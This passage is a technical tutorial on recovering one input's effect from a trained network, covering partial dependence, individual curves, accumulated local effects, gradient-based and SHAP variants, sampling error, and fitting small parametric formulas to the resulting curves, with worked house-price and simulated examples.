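# Recovering the Effect of One Input from a Deep Network by Fitting a Parametric Curve

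## What a one-input summary of a deep network is

A deep network is a machine learning model that turns its inputs into an output through several layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the numbers in those layers, called weights, so that the outputs come close to the known answers in a dataset. A one-input summary is a short description of how the output changes when one input changes. It can be a curve on a plot or a small formula that follows the curve closely. For example, a bank that scores loan applications with a network will want to know how income affects the score, which nobody can read off the weights.

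The trained network is a function f(x, z), where x is the single input whose effect somebody wants to know and z is all the other inputs. For a network that predicts house prices, x might be the floor area and z the district, the age of the building and so on. For a language model, x might be a sum of money in the prompt and z the rest of the prompt.

### The number that a network lacks

In the simplest models, one number describes how an input affects the prediction. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) use a straight line to predict pupils' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades, using data from schools in Portugal, where grades run from 0 to 20. The predicted mathematics grade is 10.46 for a pupil with the average Portuguese grade, plus 0.77 for every point above that average. The 0.77 fully describes the effect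 of the Portuguese grade on the prediction, and it is the same for weak and strong pupils.

They then train a three-layer network on all the features in the data. The mean squared error on pupils outside the training data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, though some of that gain presumably comes from the extra inputs rather than the network itself. However, no single weight can now be read as the effect of an input. A high value of one weight might raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the rest of the network.

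One can still raise a single pupil's Portuguese grade by a point and see how much the prediction changes. Statisticians call this change a marginal effect. In a nonlinear model, marginal effects are not constant because they depend on the other inputs, as *NIMO* (2025) points out. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) call the coefficients of linear regression "the ideal form of an interpretable feature effect" and argue against replacing them with a single average when the model is nonlinear.

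Even in models much simpler than deep networks, the effect of an input depends on the output scale, the form in which one reads the output. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, has a coefficient for each input, but the coefficient is a constant effect only on the log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the outcome occurs. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to about 73%, but a probability of 95% only to about 98%.

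A single number can therefore be an inadequate summary of the effect of x for two reasons. The effect can change along x itself, as when the hundredth square metre adds more to a price than the three-hundredth, and a curve shows this change. The effect can also change with z, which a curve in x alone doesn't show.

### Floor area and district

*Feature Interaction*, a chapter of an online textbook, has a small example that makes the second problem concrete. *Feature Interaction* imagines a model that predicts the price of a house from its size and its district, with two versions of the predictions:

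| District | House | Price without interaction | Price with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Small | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Bad | Big | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Good | Small | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Good | Big | 300,000 | 400,000 |

Without interaction, every price is a base of 150,000, plus 100,000 if the house is big and 50,000 if the district is good. The part of the price that depends on size alone is the main effect of size. A model like this one, whose output is a sum of functions of one input each, is called an additive model. Summarizing each input of such a model separately loses no information.

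With interaction, the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Size is now worth 100,000 in the bad district and 200,000 in the good one, so the sum is 100,000 too low for a big house in a good district. Neither input alone accounts for the difference.

The split between main effect and interaction depends partly on which district is the baseline. If it is the good district, size has an effect of 200,000, with a correction of minus 100,000 for the bad district, and the four prices stay the same. Averaging the effect over houses avoids having to choose a baseline, but any such average depends on the mix of houses. The average effect of size is 150,000 if half the houses are in each district, and 125,000 if three quarters are in the bad one. Neither average is the effect for any house in the table.

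Decision trees and tree ensembles also come up constantly in this subject. A decision tree sorts houses by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the floor area is above 100 square metres or whether the district is a good one, and predicts one price for each final group. A tree ensemble combines many such trees. A random forest averages their predictions, while gradient boosting adds up small trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. A tree that uses both size and district can give big houses in good districts their own price, so it can represent the interaction in the table. If every tree has only one question, the ensemble is additive.

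A parametric function is a formula with a fixed form and some adjustable numbers, its parameters. For example, "the price rises by the same amount every time the floor area doubles" describes a logarithmic curve with two parameters, the starting level and the amount per doubling. Fitting the formula means choosing the two values that bring it closest to the curve being summarized. The formula is appealing because it has only two or three parameters, each with a meaning, whereas a deep network has far too many to read.

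### From boosted trees to any model

The best-known curve of this kind, partial dependence, comes from work on tree ensembles. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced it alongside gradient boosting, as one of the tools for interpreting the boosted trees. Partial dependence is the model's average output when x is set to a given value in every case and z is left unchanged. One demonstration used a model of income trained on 9,409 questionnaires from shopping-mall customers around San Francisco. The curve for age rose to a peak at 45 to 54 years and then fell.

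That averaging works with any model that can be fed altered inputs and whose outputs can be read, and the 2001 paper already named neural networks as a possible use. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, mention work from 2000 that plotted a neural network's predictions against each variable in turn. Still, the early applications of partial dependence that they list used tree ensembles, where the method began. Researchers applied it to a voter mobilisation experiment, criminal justice forecasts and the habitat of a freshwater eel.

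Software for these curves also became more general. In scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, the older function, *sklearn.ensemble.partial_dependence.partial_dependence*, accepted only a fitted gradient boosting model. According to the release notes for *Version 0.21* (2019), scikit-learn added plots for "any regressor or classifier", provided the classifier can output probabilities. This generality is now textbook material. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) list partial dependence among the methods that work with any model after training in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers.

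### What a formula adds to a plot

The simplest reason to fit a formula to a curve you already have is that a few numbers are easier to compare than a stack of plots. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked language models to rate, from −50 to +50, how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. They then fitted curves in which the strength of the rating grows as the amount raised to some power. An exponent of 1 gives a straight line, and a lower exponent gives a curve that flattens as the sums get larger.

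When each prompt contained only one sum of money, the exponents for nine models ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, compared with a standard human estimate of about 0.88. Doubling the money raises the value people place on it by about 84%. It raises the rating by about 29% for the model with the highest exponent and barely changes it for the model with the lowest. The formula makes this comparison possible, but the comparison is loose because the human figure comes from choices, not ratings.

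But a model's exponent can change with the prompt. When two of the models rated many sums together in one prompt, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. The surrounding prompt is part of z, so it interacts with the input, as the district did in the house example.

A formula also predicts the output at values of x where nobody has computed it yet, so it can be tested by checking those predictions. Sometimes they are more accurate than the network's own. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) replaces components of neural networks with short formulas. In one test on the Lorenz system, a set of equations with chaotic behaviour, the result predicted better than the original network. This is encouraging, but the test was favourable because there was a short exact law to find, and there is no reason to expect one behind house prices.

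This kind of summary requires an assumption about the curve's shape. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen language models the same 30 messages, one per day, from a simulated user who slides into psychosis. Human raters scored how far each model treated the conversation as a clinical matter, and the researchers fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the scores, with one parameter for the day of the midpoint and another for the steepness. The curves fit the three Claude 4.5 models very well, accounting for at least 96% of the variation in their scores, with midpoints between days 2.5 and 4.9.

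For Claude Opus 3 the figure was 7%. That model alternated between naive and clinical replies and never settled on either, so its curve had no midpoint. A fitting routine will usually return a midpoint anyway, so any report of the parameters has to include the curve fit, meaning how closely the formula matches the curve. In this example, the curve against days also does not isolate the effect of time, because the content of the messages changes from day to day and the conversation gets longer.

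A poorly chosen formula can also hide an abrupt change in an input's effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, computed the partial dependence of house prices on air pollution for three tree-based models, using data from 506 areas of Boston. Predicted prices hardly changed with pollution until it reached about 0.67 on the data's scale, where they dropped. The original economic study of these data had assumed a smooth relationship. Trees tend to produce steps, so the drop might be partly due to the type of model, but fitting a gentle slope from the start would have hidden it.

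### Three claims that one curve can seem to support

Suppose a logarithmic formula fits a network's curve of price against floor area almost perfectly. Someone might claim that predicted prices rise this way on average. A stronger claim is that the prediction for any given house would rise this way if the house were larger. A third claim explains the predictions, either by the network's internals (it computes a logarithm somewhere inside) or by the world (buyers really do pay for space this way). People easily move from one claim to the next, but each needs different evidence.

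The claim about the average is the most modest. Supporting it requires the average curve, a statement of which cases were averaged, and a check that the formula fits. The claim can hold even if individual houses don't follow the curve.

A claim about individual cases needs a curve for each case, because the average can be badly misleading. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations in which the outcome rises by 5 per unit of x when a third variable is zero or above, and falls by 5 per unit when it is below zero. Each situation arises about half the time. They trained boosted trees on the data, and the partial dependence curve for x came out nearly flat. A reader would conclude from it that x does not matter, although x strongly affects the outcome in every case. The individual curves, which show the output for one case as x varies and the other inputs stay fixed, split into a rising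 group and a falling group.

Claims about the network's internals or about the world go further, because even a complete set of outputs can't settle them. Two networks can give identical outputs but compute them differently, so a claim about internals calls for experiments on the network's parts. As an example of a claim about the world, Zhao and Hastie cite a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the better care saved lives. A summary of how asthma affects the model's output could be perfectly accurate, but a doctor who took it as a fact about asthma would wrongly send asthmatic patients home.

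Computing a partial dependence curve involves changing x and recording the model's output. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, a chapter from the same textbook as the house-price example, explains that the relationship is therefore causal for the model, but "not necessarily for the real world". *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) likewise allows that an explanation can be full and valid for a model yet entirely specious about reality. Drawing causal conclusions about the real world requires assumptions about what causes what, or an experiment outside the model.

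Freiesleben and colleagues think much of the disagreement about interpretation methods comes from confusing these purposes. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against a known standard, and may well care how it behaves on a house that could never exist. A scientist who hopes to learn about houses from the model doesn't need to know how it behaves on impossible ones.

Even a claim about the same model in a different task needs its own test. Marks and Vollberg also had their language models choose between gambles and sure sums of money. If the fitted rating curves captured how a model values money in general, they should have helped predict those choices. But the curves did not reliably predict them better than formulas that used only the amounts of money.

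## Computing the curve from the network

All the curves in this section come from running the network on some inputs, reading the outputs and averaging them. Curves from the same network can still look very different, depending on how the analyst reads the output, which cases they use, which values of x they try and what they average.

### The output scale

A network for a yes-or-no outcome usually computes log-odds in its last layer and then converts them to a probability. You can compute the curve from either the log-odds or the probability. The choice affects the shape of the curve and whether x interacts with the other inputs.

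Consider a model whose log-odds are 2x + z. On the log-odds scale there is no interaction, because moving x from 0 to 1 always adds 2. The same move has quite different effects on the probability:

| z | Probability at x = 0 | Probability at x = 1 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

A probability of 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05, so the effect of x now depends heavily on z. Similarly, *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) points out that a medical treatment with a constant effect on the log-odds changes the risk by different amounts for patients with different initial risks. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) accordingly defines the absence of an interaction separately for differences in probability, the logarithm of the probability, and the log-odds.

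A change of scale can also create an interaction. In the additive version of the house-price table, a big house costs 100,000 more than a small one in either district, which is 67% more in the bad district and 50% more in the good one. The "price without interaction" therefore has an interaction on the log scale.

Some interactions remain under any such change of scale. In the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues, the input of interest raised the outcome in about half the cases and lowered it in the others. Taking logarithms or converting to probabilities preserves the order of the outputs, so the direction of the effect in each case stays the same.

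The output can also be a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the model above outputs yes whenever the probability is at least 50%. Moving x from 0 to 1 then changes the decision only if z is at least −2 and below 0. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares the scales for a similar additive model, using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. An input's share depends only on its own value on the additive scale, but it also depends on the other inputs when the output is a probability or a decision.

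The order of converting and averaging also matters. For three cases with z equal to −3, 0 and 3, the average log-odds rise by 2 when x goes from 0 to 1. Their average probability rises from 0.50 to 0.71, but converting those two averages back to log-odds gives a rise of only 0.92. The safe procedure is to pick a scale and convert every output to it before averaging.

Log-odds are usually better for finding a simple formula, because converting them to probabilities adds bends and interactions. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) uses them for a model of whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a framework for rule-based prediction, likewise computes its curves on the model's linear predictor, which is the sum before any conversion. Probabilities are better for a bank that wants to know how many more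 loans will default. The same runs of the network can produce both curves, so it is usually worth looking at both.

### The cases and the values of x

Every curve needs a sample of n cases to supply realistic values of z. The choice of sample affects the curve. In the house example, the average effect of size depended on how many of the houses were in the bad district. The sample should therefore resemble the population that the claim is about. For a language model, the cases are prompts, which someone has to collect or write.

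The range of x should normally stay inside the range of the data, often well inside it, because there are few cases at the extremes. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) summarises its curves using the 10th and 90th percentiles of each input, which excludes the most extreme values.

Within that range, one has to choose a grid of K values at which to compute the curve. Even spacing is often a poor choice. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 houses, nearly all between 40 and 200 square metres, plus one mansion of 1,000. An evenly spaced grid of 20 values from 40 to 1,000 has only four values below 200, and the other sixteen fall in a range with almost no houses. A quantile grid puts the same number of cases between each pair of neighbouring values, here about 50 houses. Apley uses quantiles in all the examples, and *BRP-GABLE* divides each continuous input into 20 quantile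 intervals.

The points of a quantile grid are far apart where data are scarce, so a sudden change in the curve there can fall between two of them. Quantiles also coincide when an input has few distinct values, such as the number of bedrooms. The grid can then be the distinct values themselves.

### Individual curves and partial dependence

The individual curve for case i is the function f(x, zᵢ), in which only x varies. Partial dependence is the average of these curves:

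PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(x, zᵢ)

The computation takes four steps:

1. Choose the output scale, the n cases and the K grid values.
2. Take one case, replace its x with each grid value in turn, leave its z alone, and record the K outputs. Together they form that case's individual curve.
3. Do the same for every other case.
4. At each grid value, average the n outputs.

Computing the curves requires n × K evaluations of the network. With 1,000 cases and 50 grid values, that is 50,000 evaluations, which take little compute for a small network but a lot for a large language model. Averaging the curves to get partial dependence adds almost no computation. Anyone who has computed partial dependence therefore already has the individual curves, which are worth keeping. Step 2 can also produce combinations that no real case resembles, such as a one-room flat of 300 square metres. A later section discusses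 this problem.

A plot of individual curves is often hard to read because the curves start at very different heights. Goldstein and colleagues suggest subtracting from each curve its own value at a reference point, usually the smallest or largest x in the data. All the curves then meet at that point, and any spread elsewhere comes from differences in the effect of x. They tried this on a random forest that predicts Boston house prices, with the age of an area's homes as x. The average curve was nearly flat, but the centred curves differed by up to about 14% of the range of prices.

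They also plot the slope of each individual curve. If x has no interactions, the individual curves are copies of one another at different heights, so they all have the same slope at any given value of x. In the Boston model, the slopes were all close to zero until age reached about 60 on the data's scale, after which some were positive and others negative.

Checking whether the individual curves are parallel also helps in choosing the output scale. For the model with log-odds 2x + z, the curves are parallel straight lines on the log-odds scale but bent and non-parallel on the probability scale. If the curves are nearly parallel on only one of two reasonable scales, a single curve will describe the network much better on that scale.

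### Averaging over cases near each value

Partial dependence assigns every value of x to every case, even when the combination is implausible. At each value of x, the alternatives use only the cases already near it.

The simplest of them is the conditional mean, the average output for cases whose actual x is close to the given value:

M(x) = average of f(xᵢ, zᵢ) over the cases with xᵢ near x

This method needs only the network's ordinary outputs for the n cases, so it takes n evaluations. But it mixes the effect of x with the effect of whatever tends to accompany x. If large houses are mostly in good districts, the curve for floor area also includes part of the value of the district. Apley compares this to the regression error of leaving out a relevant variable that is correlated with x.

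Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley's paper introduced, avoid this by averaging changes in the output instead of the output itself. The computation goes as follows:

1. Divide the range of x into K bins with edges b₀, b₁, …, b_K, usually at quantiles.
2. For each case, run the network twice, once with x at the lower edge of the case's own bin and once with x at the upper edge. Leave z alone, and subtract the first output from the second.
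3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. To get the curve at x, add up the averages of all the bins from the lowest to the one that contains x.
5. Shift the whole curve up or down so that its average over the cases is zero.

Before the final shift, the formula is

ALE(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(bₖ, zᵢ) − f(bₖ₋₁, zᵢ)]

where the first sum runs over the bins up to x, the second over the cases in bin k, and nₖ is the number of those cases.

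Suppose one bin runs from 60 to 80 square metres and the next from 80 to 100. If the network's prediction rises by 40,000 on average when floor area goes from 60 to 80 for houses in the first bin, and by 30,000 when it goes from 80 to 100 for houses in the second, the curve rises by 70,000 between 60 and 100. Each difference compares two predictions for the same house, so whatever its district adds to both cancels out. No house has its floor area changed by more than 20 square metres.

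ALE needs 2n evaluations for n observations, regardless of the number of bins. Apley timed ALE and partial dependence on a laptop, using a boosted-tree model that predicts income from census data on 30,162 people. Each ALE curve took about 9 seconds with 500 bins, and each partial dependence curve took about 9 minutes with 100 grid values. The two methods gave nearly identical curves. A network would need the same number of evaluations as the boosted-tree model.

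| Curve | Evaluations of the network | With 1,000 cases and 50 grid values or bins |
|---|---|---|
| Individual curves | n × K | 50,000 |
| Partial dependence | n × K | 50,000 |
| Conditional mean | n | 1,000 |
| ALE | 2n | 2,000 |

ALE takes little computation, but it loses some precision. With 1,000 cases and 50 bins, each bin average comes from 20 cases, and an error in one bin shifts every later point on the curve. Very narrow bins therefore make the curve noisy, but widening them too much makes it coarse. ALE also describes only changes in the prediction. The curve's height is set by convention, so it can't be read as a predicted price the way partial dependence can.

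ALE works for any model whose inputs one can alter. *Accumulated Local Effects and Graph Neural Networks for link prediction* (2025), for example, applies it to networks that predict which items in a graph are connected.

### Using the network's gradients

The software used to train a deep network can already compute gradients, so it can also compute the gradient of the output with respect to x for every case. This gradient measures how fast the output changes as x changes.

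Gkolemis, Dalamagas and Diou (2022), in *DALE*, use this to replace step 2 of ALE. Their method, Differential Accumulated Local Effects, takes the gradient at each case exactly as it is in the data. It averages the gradients in each bin, multiplies by the width of the bin and adds up the results. With K bins of equal width Δx, the formula before centring is

DALE(x) = Δx Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ ∂f/∂x (xᵢ, zᵢ)

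The method doesn't alter the inputs of any case, so it never evaluates the network on an artificial house. The gradients don't depend on the bins, so one can compute them once, store them and try different bin widths. Because different bins contain different cases, one can calculate a standard error for the curve directly from the spread of the gradients within each bin.

DALE is much faster than ALE when computing curves for many inputs, since one pass gives the gradients for all of them. With 100,000 simulated cases, 100 inputs and a network of six hidden layers, ALE took 15 minutes and DALE took a few seconds. DALE has no speed advantage for a single input, which is the task here. On a six-layer network that predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, one curve took 0.85 seconds with ALE and 1.17 seconds with DALE. Curves for all eleven inputs took 10.9 seconds with ALE and 1.39 seconds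 with DALE.

A better reason to use gradients for one input is their accuracy when the bins are wide. Gkolemis and colleagues computed the curve for the hour of the day with 200 bins, used it as the reference, and then reduced the number of bins to 25. The squared error of ALE reached 79% of the variance of the reference curve, compared with 3% for DALE. This measures the stability of the curves rather than their accuracy, because nobody knows the exact curve for that network. But DALE also did better in a simulation where the correct curve was known. The simulation replaced the network with a hand-written function designed to behave wildly away from the data, so it is an unusually bad case for ALE.

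DALE, which uses gradients, is an unbiased estimate of ALE if the output is a straight line in x within each bin, but it can be wrong if the output bends. For example, if a network's predicted price jumps between 99 and 101 square metres and the dataset has no houses of that size, the gradients at the actual houses can miss the jump completely. Ordinary ALE would include it, because it evaluates the network at both edges of the bin.

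The method also needs access to the network's internals and an input that can vary continuously. A sum of money written in a prompt doesn't meet the second condition, because a language model receives it as discrete pieces of text. One can change £5 to £6 and compare the outputs, but there is no gradient with respect to the amount.

### SHAP dependence plots

Another common plot uses Shapley values. If we supply a case's inputs to the model one at a time, the model's expected output may change when we add x. The Shapley value of x for that case is the average of this change over all possible orders of the inputs. A SHAP dependence plot, named after a popular method for computing these values, has one dot per case, with x on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical axis.

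Cases with the same x can have different Shapley values when x interacts with other inputs, so the dots generally form a cloud. *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022) shows that the dots lie on a single curve if x enters the model additively. This is the partial dependence curve, apart from a vertical shift. If the model is additive in log-odds, this holds only if the Shapley values are also on the log-odds scale.

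### One function with three different curves

The averages can differ completely even for a simple function. Let f = xz, where x and z are standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.9. Each case's individual curve is a straight line through the origin with slope z.

Partial dependence is x times the average of z. That average is 0, so the curve is flat at 0. For the conditional mean, only cases near the given x count, and their average z is 0.9x. Multiplying by x gives 0.9x². For ALE, the average slope among the cases near x is 0.9x, and adding up those slopes gives 0.45x² plus a constant. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Interpretation*, derive all three results for any correlation. (Apley's 2016 paper prints an ALE curve twice as steep for this example, but its own definition gives 0.45x².)

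It is easier to see what these curves mean by following x from 1 to 2:

| Curve | Change from x = 1 to x = 2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | How much would the average output change if x went from 1 to 2 in every case, with z unchanged? |
| Conditional mean | 2.7 | How much higher is the output for cases that have x = 2 than for cases that have x = 1? |
| ALE | 1.35 | What do the small effects of x add up to, if each is averaged over the cases found at that value? |

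Partial dependence is 0 because the output rises for cases with positive z and falls by the same amount for cases with negative z. The conditional mean is large because cases with a higher x also have a higher z, on average 1.8 at x = 2 against 0.9 at x = 1. Liu and colleagues show how to split the conditional mean into the ALE curve and a remainder from the inputs that change with x. Here x and z contribute 1.35 each.

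These answers are all correct, but they don't describe any single case. For a case with z = 0.9, the network's output rises in a straight line, by 0.9 as x goes from 1 to 2. The ALE curve is quadratic only because it is computed from cases with higher z as x increases. Someone who fitted a quadratic to it would get an excellent fit and might wrongly conclude that the network squares x.

Apley calls the question of which main effect is more meaningful in this example "largely academic", because with such a strong interaction no one-input curve should be read on its own. This seems right, but the example is still useful for showing when the three curves differ. If x is independent of the other inputs, they all have the same shape. If the model is additive, partial dependence and ALE still agree under any correlation, but the conditional mean does not. For f = x + z with the same correlation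 of 0.9, partial dependence and ALE rise by 1 per unit of x, while the conditional mean rises by 1.9.

Liu and colleagues therefore suggest plotting all three curves on one graph, each centred at zero. If only the conditional mean differs from the other two, x is correlated with other inputs that matter, but its effect is mostly additive. If partial dependence and ALE differ from each other, either x interacts with an input it is correlated with, or partial dependence is wrong because it uses the network's predictions outside the data. With a grid of 50 values, computing all three curves takes about 6% more computation than partial dependence alone.

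However, the three curves can agree even when the inputs interact. If f = xz and the correlation between x and z is 0 instead of 0.9, all three curves are flat. But x still affects the output in almost every case, which only the individual curves show.

### Errors from the model and from the sample

A curve from a finite sample is an estimate, and a different sample would give a somewhat different curve. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, work out where the errors in partial dependence and ALE come from. They compare the estimated curve with the true one, meaning the same kind of curve computed from the function that generated the data. The average squared error at a given x is

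(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

Model bias is the error that remains after averaging over many models, each trained on fresh data. For example, a method that always smooths away a sharp bend has model bias at that bend. Model variance is how much the curve changes from one trained model to the next. The two estimation terms come from computing a trained model's curve on a limited sample of cases. Estimation bias is the systematic gap between the computed curve and the one unlimited data would give for the same model. Estimation variance is the random variation in the computed curve from one sample to another.

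Which of the four terms count as errors depends on the purpose of the curve. All four are errors if the purpose is to learn about house prices. If the purpose is to describe one particular network, only the two estimation terms are errors, because the curve should show the network's mistakes about the world.

For partial dependence, the estimation variance at each x is the variance of the individual curves there, divided by the number of cases, n. Once the curves are centred, only interactions contribute to it, so an input without interactions needs very few cases. For ALE, the estimation variance is roughly proportional to K/n, where K is the number of bins. This variance also comes from interactions, because without them every case in a bin gives the same difference.

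Partial dependence has no estimation bias when it is computed on cases the model was not trained on. ALE can still have some bias because of the width of its bins and because some bins may be empty. The theory offers no such guarantee for training cases, and practitioners disagree about whether to use them. Some prefer training data because there is more of it. Others worry that an overfitted model, which has learned accidents of its training data, will behave unusually on those cases.

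Heiß and colleagues tested this on data simulated from three known functions. The first had two interacting inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the second was a standard test function with several kinds of curvature, and the third was a physics formula for wave interference. They used samples of 1,250 and 10,000 cases. They fitted boosted trees and additive models built from splines (smooth curves made of joined pieces) with pairwise interactions. For each kind of model, they fitted a well-tuned version and a deliberately overfitted one.

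The researchers computed the curves for each model in three ways. In the first, they trained the model on all the cases and computed the curve on the same cases. In the second, they trained it on 80% of the cases and computed the curve on the other 20%. In the third, five-fold cross-validation, they trained five models, each on a different four fifths of the data, computed a curve for each on the remaining fifth, and averaged the five curves. They repeated everything 30 times with new data.

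The feared bias from training data turned out to be negligible, even for the overfitted models. The size of the sample mattered much more. These are the variances of the curve for one of the two correlated inputs, with overfitted boosted trees and 1,250 cases:

| Cases used for the curve | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.082 | 0.101 |
| Held-out data | 0.086 | 0.528 |
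| Cross-validation | 0.051 | 0.152 |

Holding data out barely affected partial dependence but made the variance of ALE five times as large. Nearly all of that increase was estimation variance. The comparison puts ALE at a disadvantage, because the held-out fifth contained 250 cases and the grid had 100 values, which leaves two or three cases per bin. Fewer bins would presumably have reduced the variance. The same pattern appeared at a much smaller scale with well-tuned trees, where the ALE variances were 0.009, 0.026 and 0.008.

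Cross-validation usually had the lowest variance, though not in every comparison, as the ALE column shows. It helped most with overfitted models, since averaging five of them cancels some of the errors specific to each model. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* uses a similar five-fold procedure with random forests. Heiß and colleagues consider training data safe and often preferable, and recommend cross-validation as an alternative when overfitting is a concern.

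This advice may not carry over to deep networks. The study tested only splines and boosted trees, on data with few inputs, and a large network can memorise its training cases far more thoroughly than a spline can. Cross-validation is also poorly suited to describing one finished network. It requires training five new networks, which may take too much compute, and the averaged curve describes those five rather than the one in use. A precaution that requires no retraining is to compute the curve for the finished network twice, on equally large samples of training and held-out cases, and check whether the two curves differ by more than their sampling error.

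## Fitting a small formula to the curve

Fitting a formula requires a target, which is the values the formula should approximate. For a network that predicts house prices, the target could be the average curve of price against floor area, the individual curves of all the houses, or the output of a new network that receives only the floor area. A logarithm might fit any of these well, but it would describe something different in each case.

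### The average curve, the individual curves or a new network

The formula is usually fitted to the average curve (partial dependence), which in two cases has the same shape as the function of x inside the model. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, consider a model that uses x only through some function g(x). If the model adds g(x) to a function of the other inputs z, partial dependence is g(x) plus a constant. If it multiplies g(x) by a function h(z), partial dependence is g(x) times the average of h(z). A formula from the right family therefore recovers the shape of g, though not its height or scale. But if the average of h(z) is zero, as it was for f = xz in the previous section, the curve is flat whatever the shape of g.

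Most networks combine x with the other inputs in more complicated ways, and then the average curve can have a shape that no individual curve has. Suppose every individual curve is an exponential decay e^(−ax), with a rate a that differs between cases. If the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average curve is exactly 1/(1 + x), which is a power function. At x = 9 the average is 0.1, while the curve with the average rate, e^(−x), is about 0.0001.

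Psychologists have run into this problem with real data. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* cites an analysis of 475 people learning skills, in which an exponential fitted more than 80% of the individual curves better than a power function, although the power function fitted the averaged data better. In the paper's own forgetting data, the power function's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's for individual people, but the difference was negligible when the researchers fitted one curve to all 921 data points.

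Fitting one formula to all the individual curves at once does not solve the problem. With squared error and the same grid for every case, the total error splits into two parts:

Σᵢ Σₖ [f(xₖ, zᵢ) − g(xₖ)]² = n Σₖ [PD(xₖ) − g(xₖ)]² + Σᵢ Σₖ [f(xₖ, zᵢ) − PD(xₖ)]²

Here g is the formula being fitted. Only the first part depends on g, so fitting g to the individual curves gives the same best parameters as fitting it to their average. The second part is the spread of the individual curves around their average, which no formula in x alone can reduce. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) subtracts each individual curve's mean from it, so that only interactions contribute to this spread.

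Fitting the formula to each curve is often more useful than fitting it to the average curve. This needs no further evaluations of the network, and it gives a set of parameters for every case. If the exponents of a power function range from 0.2 to 1.5 across houses, the exponent of the average curve describes few of the houses.

Training a new network on x alone estimates a different quantity. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, with squared error and enough data, such a network's best possible output at each x is the average outcome among cases with that x. If the full network is also as accurate as possible, this equals the average of the full network's outputs for the same cases, which is the conditional mean from the previous section. If the new network learns from the full network's outputs instead of the real outcomes, it approaches that conditional mean even when the full network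 makes mistakes.

In the earlier example of f = x + z with correlated inputs, a network trained on x alone would therefore learn a slope of 1.9 instead of 1. Fitting a formula to the houses' actual floor areas and predicted prices, without computing a curve first, has the same flaw. Both procedures show how well x alone predicts the output, rather than the effect of x inside the full network.

### Formula families and their parameters

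A handful of families covers most smooth one-input curves:

| Family | Formula | Meaning of the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bx | Each unit of x adds b |
| Logarithmic | a + b ln x | Each doubling of x adds 0.69b |
| Power | a + bxᶜ | Each doubling of x multiplies the distance from a by 2ᶜ |
| Logistic | a + b/(1 + e^(−k(x − m))) | The curve goes from a to a + b, is halfway at m and has slope bk/4 there |
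| Saturating | a + b(1 − e^(−x/s)) | The curve starts at a, covers 63% of the distance to a + b by x = s, and levels off |
| Piecewise linear | Straight segments joined end to end | Each joint has a position and a height |

Some of these parameters depend on the units of x. If floor area changes from square metres to square feet, the slope of a line becomes about eleven times smaller. The b of a logarithm and the exponent of a power function stay the same, which makes them easier to compare across datasets. But a logarithm needs positive values of x. Analysts often use ln(1 + x) for counts that include zero, which makes b depend on the units again.

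Two families of curves can have the same ceiling but approach it differently. *Learning to explore the structure of kinematic objects in a virtual environment* explains the difference for people who get faster with practice. On an exponential curve, each trial closes the same share of the remaining gap, say 20%. On a power curve with a floor, that share shrinks with practice. Anyone who reads a ceiling off a fitted formula should know which of these patterns the formula assumes.

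Power functions and logarithms are hard to tell apart. As c approaches 0, (xᶜ − 1)/c approaches ln x, so a power function with a small exponent is almost a logarithm. This may be why *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, a survey of forgetting data, found that when one of the two families fits well, the other usually does too.

### Error measures, starting values and weights

The standard method is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the formula and the curve. A common alternative is the Huber loss, which squares small gaps but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so a single odd point has less influence. This helps with an ALE curve made noisy by narrow bins. But on a partial dependence curve, an odd point may be a real jump in the network's output, such as the drop in Boston house prices at high pollution, and giving it less weight would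 hide the most interesting part of the curve.

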